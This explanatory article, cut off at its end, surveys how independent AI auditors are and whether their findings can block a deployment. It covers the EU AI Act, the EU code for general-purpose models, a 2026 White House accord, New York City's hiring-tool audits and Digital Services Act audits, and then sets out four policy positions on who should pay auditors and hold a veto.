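# Independence and Blocking Power for AI Auditors: Who Should Pay Them and Whether They May Stop a Deployment

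## What an AI audit is and what makes an auditor independent

In an AI audit, an auditor gathers evidence about an AI system or the company behind it, compares that evidence with criteria set in advance, and reports a conclusion. The system may be a program that ranks job applicants, software that reads X-rays, or a general-purpose model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The idea comes from older fields, mainly financial auditing. Audits appeal to governments and customers because outsiders can rarely see how an AI company trained a system, what its own tests found, or whether its advertised safeguards work.

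AI companies, governments and researchers broadly agree that outside checks are useful. They disagree about who may carry them out, who should pay, and what should happen when the auditor finds a problem. These questions matter most for high-risk systems, meaning those whose failure could seriously harm health, safety, rights or the public (the EU's AI Act gives the term a narrower legal meaning). Critics of current practice often ask both for an auditor who is independent of the company and for an audit that can stop a deployment, but a country could grant either without the other.

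### Audits, evaluations, internal reviews and inspections

People use the word "audit" loosely in AI. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) warns that people who use the word often start from different assumptions and so talk past each other. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a comparison of nine industries by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, uses it to include exploratory testing and monitoring. *Conformity assessment* (2020), ISO/IEC's international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines an audit more narrowly, as a process of obtaining information about something and judging objectively how far it meets "specified requirements". Someone must define these requirements before the audit starts, because without them the auditor can describe a system but cannot pass or fail it.

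An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as how many hacking problems it solves or how often it agrees to help a user build a weapon. The score is one kind of evidence an auditor may use. An auditor also checks whether the score crosses a limit the company set for itself, whether the safeguards it promised at that limit exist, and whether managers followed their own release procedure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors of the most capable models use non-public information to check the company's claims and to judge its systems and practices against outside standards. It warns of "abstraction error", which means testing one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole company.

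An audit of software also becomes outdated faster than an audit of last year's accounts. Ema and colleagues point out that a system that keeps learning can give different answers to the same input before and after an update. Brundage and colleagues think some audit conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks, and they propose that each conclusion expire automatically when its underlying assumptions change.

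In an internal review, the company's own staff examine the product. They know it well and can usually see more of it than any outsider. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, objected that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Some companies keep an internal audit department apart from the product teams, which can make reviewers independent of those teams but hardly of their employer.

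A regulator's inspection differs legally because a public agency can typically demand entry or records without the company's consent. But agencies have few inspectors. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed audit systems across American industries and found that public inspections more often follow a complaint or a risk score than cover every firm. A test run by a public agency can also be flawed. For years the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a regular trial of facial recognition software without measuring whether errors differed between demographic groups. It began measuring this after outside researchers exposed the problem, and found that the software misidentified African American and Asian people as much as 100 times as often as it did white men.

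### First, second and third parties

Auditors classify reviews by the reviewer's relation to what is reviewed. Suppose a vendor sells software that scores job interviews. If the vendor's own staff check whether the scores disadvantage women, the review is first-party. If an employer who may buy the software tests it, or hires a consultant to test it, the review is second-party. A third-party review is done by a body that is independent of the vendor and would not use the software itself.

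An auditor's independence depends on control and interest, not on employment alone. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an outside consultant who acts for the vendor and under its control still performs a first-party review. This makes some real cases hard to classify, such as the audit that HireVue, which sells hiring software, hired the consultancy ORCAA to perform on its product. HireVue managed the release of the results, and Raji and colleagues cite the conflicting accounts that followed as evidence that a company can distort even a hired outsider's work if it controls publication.

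The sources also classify regulators differently. ISO/IEC counts those that protect consumers as second parties, because they represent users, while Raji and colleagues give US Food and Drug Administration officials examining a medical AI tool as an example of a third party. A larger problem is that ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's "control or authority" and does not mention fees, so a firm that the vendor picks and pays may call itself a third party. Raji and colleagues note that others would not call such a firm's work "external" oversight for that reason.

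### Five questions about an auditor

Since the label settles so little, it helps to ask about the arrangement piece by piece.

Stein and colleagues rank four types of auditor by how independent each could be. They rank public bodies highly because the public scrutinises them. An auditor appointed by the government has a reason to be careful, because careful work helps it win the next appointment, whereas one selected by the company has a reason to be lenient. Internal auditors serve private interests. The ranking is idealised, and Stein and colleagues add that many government-appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, for instance because they also sell consulting. AI developers see the choice of auditor as theirs. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of those developers, describes outside assessment as a complement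 to internal testing, for use "where appropriate".

A financial tie is any fee, share, loan, grant, job prospect or benefit in kind that links the auditor's interests to the company's. The most common arrangement is the company-pays model, in which the audited company selects and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues would forbid fees that depend on the result, but they doubt this is enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring the next contract. They also want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. Specialist auditors could find that hard to meet because so few companies develop frontier AI, and Brundage and colleagues suggest the threshold may have to be higher.

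An auditor's independence depends partly on who grants access to the model. An auditor with "black-box" access can only send a model questions and read its answers, while "white-box" access includes the model's internal components and training data. In every other audit system that Raji and colleagues examined, the auditor had some way to get confidential information. AI developers mostly grant access through individually negotiated contracts, which lets them influence the timing and scope of the work. Access can also influence an auditor much as a fee can, because an evaluator whose reputation depends on seeing models before release has something to lose by annoying the company.

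An auditor's independence depends partly on who controls publication. A non-disclosure agreement can let the company release good results and withhold bad ones. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting the company correct factual errors and giving the public a redacted version, while the board and in some cases a regulator receive the full text. Current practice is less consistent, and sometimes outsiders do not even learn who the evaluator was.

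Even if an auditor is publicly appointed and funded, has full access and may publish its findings, the company it audits could still be free to ignore them. The British and American government AI institutes have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed voluntarily.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants have worked on auditor independence for longer than anyone in AI, and AI auditors borrow much of their vocabulary. The ethics code of the accountants' international ethics board (IESBA, 2025) divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind, which many writers call independence in fact, means that nothing compromises the auditor's professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity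 or scepticism had been compromised. This hypothetical outsider need not be an accountant but knows all the relevant facts.

The second half exists because nobody can directly observe whether an auditor is biased. Rules instead regulate shares, fees and job offers, which can be checked, so they will sometimes exclude an honest auditor and admit a biased one. Excluding honest auditors is a real problem in AI, where many of the people able to do the work hold equity in the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which the lead auditor may hold no direct stake in the company and everyone else on the team must disclose any stake they have.

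The code names five threats to an accountant's judgment, and each has a counterpart in AI.

- Self-interest is the pull of a financial or other stake. An evaluation firm that earns most of its income from one developer has a reason to keep that developer content.
- Self-review arises when auditors must judge their own earlier work. A firm might help a developer design a filter against questions about biological weapons, and then audit the filter.
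- Advocacy means promoting the client's position until objectivity suffers. An auditor who has told legislators that a client's model needs no new regulation will struggle to report that it is dangerous.
- Familiarity comes from a long or close relationship. A former member of a developer's safety team may go easy on old colleagues, and so may an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access to its systems and staff.
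- Intimidation is pressure, real or perceived, that deters the auditor from acting objectively. A developer might hint that a harsh report will end the evaluator's access. Raji and colleagues describe a case involving employees: Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models. A company cannot dismiss an outside auditor in that way, but it can decline to renew the contract.

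IESBA says accountants must remove the cause of a threat to their independence, apply safeguards that reduce the threat to an acceptable level, or give up the work. The available options depend on the kind of tie. An auditor who owns shares can sell them, but a firm that built the filter being audited cannot undo that work and may have to leave the audit to someone else. The usual safeguard against familiarity is a cooling-off period, a required gap between working for a company and auditing it, in either order. Because there are so few AI specialists, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees take on narrow technical tasks under another lead auditor where a long gap would exclude too many specialists.

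### What force a finding can have

Suppose an auditor finds that the interview software marks down older applicants. The consequences depend on the audit's legal force, which has five degrees.

1. Private advice. The auditor tells the vendor, who may repair the software, ignore the finding or keep it secret.
2. A published report. Employers, applicants and their lawyers learn of the problem. Nobody has to act, but publicity has some force of its own: Raji and colleagues credit outside investigations of algorithms with voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits and the recall or redesign of products.
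3. A duty to respond. The vendor must answer the finding by a deadline, either with a repair or with written reasons for refusing one. Sales can continue meanwhile.
4. A certificate before sale. The vendor may not sell the software until a certifier approves it. Makers of many medical devices in the EU face this rule, and their certifiers are notified bodies, organisations, often private, that a member state designates for the task.
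5. An order to stop. An authority halts the use of software that is already on the market.

A reviewer gains blocking power, or a veto, when a product cannot be released without the reviewer's certificate. If the reviewer is slow or short of staff, a certificate rule keeps a possibly good product from its users, while a law that provides only for stop orders leaves a possibly bad one in use.

Someone other than the auditor can hold the power to block a deployment. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and different people can do each task. In cybersecurity audits of American nuclear plants, plant staff help collect the evidence and public bodies judge it. An AI law could similarly have a private firm write the audit report and let a government agency decide whether the deployment goes ahead.

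Payment and blocking power therefore vary separately, and all four combinations already exist.

| | Can block | Cannot block |
|---|---|---|
| **Audited company pays** | TÜV SÜD, as a notified body for medical devices | Deloitte, as an auditor of company accounts |
| **Audited company does not pay** | US Federal Aviation Administration | US National Transportation Safety Board |

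## What AI rules now require of outside auditors, and how the first mandatory audits went

Most AI rules adopted by December 2026 let developers check their own systems. Where a rule requires an outside auditor, the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, and a bad report seldom stops a deployment. The main exception is the certifier that the EU's AI Act requires for a fairly narrow set of systems. Those certifiers have hardly begun work, so the evidence on mandatory audits comes from two other laws: a New York City rule on hiring software and the EU's rules for very large online platforms.

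### Who checks a high-risk system under the EU AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024. It treats AI in certain products, such as a safety component in a lift, as high-risk if existing product law requires an outside assessment. The Act's Annex III also lists high-risk uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. A provider, the Act's word for a developer, may conclude that a listed system is not high-risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that judgment and cannot use the exemption for a system that profiles people.

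A high-risk system must undergo a conformity assessment before it is sold, to check that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment.

| Type of system | Example | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, biometrics | Emotion recognition | The provider, if it fully applies recognised standards; otherwise a notified body |
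| Annex III, the other seven headings | CV ranking, exam grading, credit scoring | The provider |
| AI in regulated products | Safety component of a lift | Whoever the product law names, usually a notified body |

For seven of the eight headings, then, no outsider takes part. The provider reviews its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. A vendor of the interview software described earlier would do all of this alone. According to the Act's preamble, legislators limited certifiers' role "at least in an initial phase" because certifiers had experience with product safety but little with these other risks. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the seven headings without a new law, but it must consider whether enough certifiers exist.

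The provider of a high-risk biometric system may assess it without a notified body only if the provider fully applies harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, or substitute specifications issued by the Commission. If neither exists when the duties take effect, every such provider will need a notified body. Delays in writing the standards could therefore give outside certifiers more work than legislators planned. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

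Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help design, develop, market or use high-risk AI systems, or represent companies that do. The article specifically lists consultancy as a conflict. These rules address the threats of self-review and advocacy fairly directly.

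These rules do much less about self-interest. Outside the police and immigration cases, a biometric provider may choose any notified body designated for the work, and another article of the Act lowers fees for small providers, so providers are plainly meant to pay. Article 31 sets no limit on the share of income a notified body may earn from one client and requires no cooling-off period for staff who move between the two.

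A notified body can examine the training and testing data, run its own tests, and gain access to the trained model if other methods prove insufficient. If it refuses a certificate, the provider may not sell the system. The body can also suspend or withdraw a certificate it has already issued. For exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life, a public authority may allow a system onto the market for a limited time before the assessment is finished. National authorities can also order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous system that the company assessed itself. Most Annex III systems have no outside audit before sale, so the power to block them belongs to a public authority and begins once they are on the market.

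None of this has been fully tested. The duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the standards were late. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to move the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### External evaluators in the EU's code for general-purpose models

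The high-risk rules do not cover a general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT unless someone builds it into a high-risk system. The Act places separate duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers must evaluate their models and test them against attack, but the Act does not specify who does the testing.

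The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. Every signatory must consider four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, offensive hacking, and harmful manipulation.

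Under one of the code's two exceptions, a developer need not bring in outsiders if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process. The developer must be able to support this comparison, for instance with test results showing that the new model is no more capable in the relevant area. This saves outsiders from repeating work on minor updates, but the developer itself makes the comparison.

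The other exception applies when a developer searches early, for instance by public call, and still finds no qualified evaluator. The developer may then proceed without one, but must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is a sensible response to a shortage of specialists, but it means the shortage does little to hold the developer back, especially since the developer judges who is qualified.

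Signatories also promise to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, including versions with fewer safeguards. This could bring in academics and others whom the company does not pay.

An evaluator under the code cannot veto a release. The developer sets the criteria for acceptable risk, applies them and reports to the Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign must show by other means that they meet the Act's requirements.

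### The White House accord

The main American federal commitment on outside audits is a promise called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it morally binding. When reporters asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people" (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

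webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's text. Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including the risk that they break into other systems, during training and deployment. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that someone repairs any faults. The company will also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls operate as intended. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company deals with what they find.

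The phrase "as intended" narrows the outside assessment considerably. Suppose a company decides to release any model that scores below a very generous limit on a hacking test. An auditor could confirm that staff ran the test, recorded the score and applied the limit, and then give the company a clean report. The accord does not clearly require anyone outside the company to judge whether the limit was reasonable. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

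The accord also has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) notes in *Schellman CEO*, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the gap is easy to confirm from the accord's text. The accord has no rule on fees, shareholdings or past consulting work, does not require publication, and gives the auditor no say over a release.

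On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and announced deadlines. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will implement technical controls. They committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The date for the board committee is less firm, as each company "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January.

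An audit needs criteria set in advance, yet the companies may hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could use that month to help shape the standards, but it would then be auditing companies against standards it had influenced. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every published date without having received an audit report.

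Some companies have gone beyond the minimum. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which mentions the accord, announces that the nonprofit METR will have employee-like access and publish its risk assessments. The accord would also permit a short, confidential review by a consulting firm instead.

### Federal testing before release

The federal government also tests some models itself. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The main concern is cybersecurity. That April, the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in widely used software had alarmed officials.

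Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests. PPC Land (2026) describes a leaked draft with a 90-day window, which the administration shortened after industry objections. The final text rules out using this part of the order to require a licence or permit to release a model. The order therefore gives federal testers no power to stop a release.

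*Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary design but objected to the director's discretion. Londoño feared that officials could use the process against a company they were already in dispute with, such as Anthropic. A public tester may have interests of its own even if it takes no money from the company it audits.

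Another objection is that the government may learn little about the companies that most need checking. Craig McDonogh, an adviser quoted by PPC Land, expects companies that already test carefully to volunteer and less careful ones to stay away without penalty. Chinese developers will not submit their models. However, only a few companies build the most capable American models, and they may well cooperate to avoid stricter rules.

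Outsiders cannot easily judge how the tests work. In August the administration reviewed its framework with the companies but did not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules", according to Fortune (2026).

The same article describes a much more forceful intervention in June 2026, when the federal government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which effectively took them off the market. Officials worked with the company on stronger security before the models became available again. The trade power the government used requires no audit or published criteria. A later section covers the constitutional question of whether the government could lawfully use such a power more broadly.

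### The bill that failed on 29 September

While the companies' leaders were at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass a binding alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). He used unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected.

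The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with authority to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to put safety plans in place and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. The reviewer would have been a public body rather than an auditor chosen by the company.

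Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, argued that companies approaching enormous share offerings could not be trusted to regulate themselves when doing so would lower their own value. Cruz shared some of the concern about safety but thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and federal standards to deal with the growing number of differing state laws. The disagreement was therefore partly about who should hold the power, and a future bill could answer Cruz's objection while keeping mandatory review.

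Earlier in September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month.

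### Audit duties that California and New York dropped

California came close to requiring outside audits of frontier developers. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The following year's bill, SB 53, was milder from the start, but a July 2025 version still required yearly independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

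SB 53 as enacted requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess both those risks and its safeguards. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none can comply by saying so. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the published framework.

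Supporters see this as a first stage. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while letting public bodies verify their claims, which produces evidence for later policy. It adds that California will still need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". That is a considerable gap, because a state agency that receives a company's risk summary may have no independent test results to compare with it. The law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

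New York considered both an independent audit requirement and a legal bar on deployment for its RAISE Act, but adopted neither. An early version required a yearly independent audit, which legislators removed before they passed the bill in June 2025. The bill they passed still prohibited a developer from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act applies from January 2027 and relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

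### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City already had some experience with mandatory audits by then. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

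The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. They disqualify anyone who helped use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not be employed by the employer or vendor, or hold a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. In practice, employers and vendors choose and pay their auditors, so these auditors can qualify as independent only if an ordinary audit fee does not count as a disqualifying interest.

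Suppose a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women. The auditor must divide the women's selection rate, 28 percent, by the highest group's rate, 40 percent, and report an "impact ratio" of 0.70. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. The law doesn't require these calculations for age or disability, so an auditor who did only the required ones would miss the bias against older applicants in the earlier example.

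American regulators have long used a ratio below 0.80 as a rough warning of discrimination. Local Law 144 bars employers from using a tool that hasn't been audited, but it sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.70 may post it and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some use no such software, and the rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgment or carries decisive weight in it. Employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider who finds no audit on a website cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring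 the law.

*Auditing Work* (2024) helps explain the small number. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the audits and found that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues also criticised the theory that disclosure would be enough, since nothing in the law stops an employer from using a tool shown to be biased.

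Enforcement was weak too. The responsible city department mostly waited for complaints, and the New York State Comptroller's review of December 2025 found that the department had received only two. Candidates are unlikely to complain about software they do not know an employer is using. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and operators misdirected most of them.

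Local Law 144 is therefore poor evidence on whether company-paid auditors are too lenient. Most of the failures came before an auditor had any findings to report. Companies classified their tools as exempt, withheld data or published nothing, and the city rarely checked. Changing who pays the auditor would have solved few of these problems, but a regulator with a list of covered tools and the power to demand the reports might have solved more.

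### Yearly audits of the largest platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act produced many more audits. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Much of what the Act regulates is AI in practice, including the systems that recommend videos, target advertisements and remove posts, though it is not an AI law. Companies must assess the serious risks their services pose to elections, children's safety and other matters, and take steps to reduce them.

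Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the company's own expense. The company also picks the auditor. In return, the article contains more specific independence rules than either the AI Act's Article 31 or Local Law 144:

- The auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
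- The same firm may not carry out these audits for more than ten years in a row.
- The fee may not depend on the result.

The company must give auditors access to relevant data and premises and may not try to influence them unduly. These provisions address some of the problems New York's auditors faced. But they leave the ordinary commercial relationship between auditor and company in place, and an audit firm may still sell the company unrelated services.

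An audit report gives an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. After either of the last two, the company has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. It may reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes what it will do instead. This is the duty to respond listed earlier. The company may keep its service running throughout. It must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit.

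Most of the first reports appeared in late November 2024, and large accounting firms wrote most of them. Overall negative opinions were common, but they are weak evidence that the auditors were strict, because the Commission's detailed rules make the overall opinion negative if the auditor reaches a negative conclusion on even one obligation. A platform that passed dozens of tests and failed one on its advertising archive would get the same overall opinion as a platform that failed most of them. The conclusions on individual obligations are more informative. They show that auditors paid by the companies were willing to record failures, though nobody knows how many failures a differently paid auditor would have found.

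Under the Commission's rules, auditors must provide "reasonable" assurance, a high standard borrowed from financial auditing, and each company must supply the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. These benchmarks can work for a duty such as answering complaints, where an auditor can sample cases and measure delays. They work less well for the duty to reduce risks to elections or to teenagers' mental health, because there is no agreed measure of success. An auditor may check that the company followed its own process but learn little about whether the risk fell. Some auditors also gave no conclusion on obligations that the Commission was already investigating, which left readers without an audit opinion on several of the most disputed issues.

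In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, written before the first reports came out, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) expected traditional audit firms to dominate the work and fit it into their standard methods, under tight deadlines and with layers of subcontractors. They thought the more ambitious technical tests that researchers had developed might then go unused. The large role of accounting firms in the first round fits part of this prediction, but does not by itself show that specialist firms would have done better. The accountants also brought established rules on evidence and conflicts of interest.

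The auditors have no power to suspend a service or impose a fine. The Commission enforces the rules. In its first major case, it opened proceedings against X in December 2023, almost a year before the first audits were published, and fined the company €120 million in December 2025 over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

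## Four positions on independence and blocking power

Critics of the current rules disagree about whether to change who pays the auditor, what happens after an unfavorable report, or both. Some people would not require an audit at all. The main proposals fall into four groups, each with a position on who should pay the auditor and how much power the auditor should have over deployment.

| Position | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What a bad finding does |
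|---|---|---|
| Separation with a veto | Someone other than the audited company | Keeps the system off the market |
| Supervised professional auditing | The company for now, under conflict rules and an audit overseer | Informs boards, customers, insurers and regulators |
| Public decision | A government tests models or licenses the testers; payment remains open | Gives a public authority grounds to block |
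| No mandate | The company, if it wants an audit | Whatever the company decides; courts deal with any harm later |

Few people hold the whole position in any row exactly as written. The first row in particular combines an argument about money, which psychologists first made about accountants, with an argument about blocking power that comes from the regulation of medicines.

### Separation with a veto

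*The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, a 1997 paper by Max Bazerman, Kimberly Morgan and George Loewenstein, argues that even honest accountants tend to favour the clients they audit. People with a stake in a question tend to read ambiguous evidence in their own favour, and they do so sincerely. Audits raise many questions on which the evidence is ambiguous, such as whether a customer will ever pay a debt. An auditor who hopes to keep a client will therefore tend to accept the client's answer and still feel impartial. If this is right, threats of punishment and appeals to professional pride will achieve little, because both work only if auditors know when they are being lenient.

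*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Don Moore, took the argument further by pointing out that people endorse someone else's biased judgment more readily than they would make the same judgment themselves. An AI developer will often present its auditor with a finished case that the model is safe enough to release, so the auditor faces the same temptation. The question of whether a safeguard is "adequate" is also vaguer than most questions in a set of accounts.

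Their remedy was milder than the 1997 title suggests. An audit firm would get a fixed-term contract with the fee set at the start. The company could not dismiss the firm during the term or rehire it afterwards. The firm could not sell the client any other services, and its staff could not take jobs there. The company could still pay for the audit, but the firm's findings would not affect what it later earned from that company. People who demand auditors with no financial ties are asking for more than this. Bazerman's work also does not directly support a veto, since a financial auditor cannot close a business.

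Raji and colleagues apply the same concern to AI. They found that most American policy proposals on algorithmic auditing relied on reviews that companies commission, carry out, pay for and control. Drawing on evidence from other industries, they conclude that AI auditors need to be chosen and paid independently of the companies they audit. They give equal weight to how auditors choose their targets, what they can see, which standards they apply and whether they publish, so an auditor with no ties to the company would still fall short without access to its systems.

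*Safe before sale* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British data and AI research body, makes the fullest case for a veto. It bases its proposal on the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires drug companies to produce evidence and get its approval before they sell a new medicine. The report proposes similar approval gates for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on. The developer would have to show that its model was safe enough, and a regulator would examine the evidence directly, with help from outside evaluators. Compulsory industry fees would fund the regulator so that it could hire those evaluators itself.

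AI companies would still provide the money under that scheme, but a developer that disliked a finding could not withhold its share or look for a more lenient evaluator. The regulator would hold the veto, as it does with medicines. A purer version, in which a private auditor's refusal legally stops a release, has fewer prominent defenders, perhaps because it is unclear to whom such an auditor would answer.

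Other critics care more about taking the decision away from the companies than about the design. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but argues that this is a reason to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Karpf notes that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was leading it and preparing to go public. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, wants "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies".

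Even a regulator with no ties to the companies may refuse too often, because the public will blame it for approving a dangerous model, while few people will hear about a useful model it delayed. Financial independence does not change this incentive. Defenders of a veto can reply that for a model that could help someone build a weapon, refusing too often is better than approving too often. This reply is much weaker for software that ranks job applicants or reads X-rays, where a delay may leave a worse human process in place.

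### Supervised professional auditing

Brundage and colleagues share much of this distrust, writing that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". They doubt that publication alone can solve the problem, since many of the relevant details are confidential and take an expert to interpret. But they propose a private auditing profession of businesses and nonprofits, because they think governments should not have to supply all the expertise, staff and speed the work demands. They point out that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to attack their systems.

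Their rules on conflicts of interest include the limits described earlier on fees, shareholdings and dependence on one client, and also require cooling-off periods and disclosure of financial relationships. They also want standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Suppose a developer approaches three firms, and one hints that it would treat a borderline result on biological weapons as a pass. A ban on shareholding would not stop the developer from hiring that firm. Standard terms could at least fix the audit's scope, the auditor's access and its freedom to choose tests before the developer picks a firm.

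To enforce the rules, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The overseer would be a nonprofit whose standards need final government approval, and it could punish auditors by withdrawing their accreditation. They also recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund separate studies of audit quality. Such checks matter because a customer cannot tell from a favourable report whether the audit was thorough.

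To help readers judge that, the proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels.

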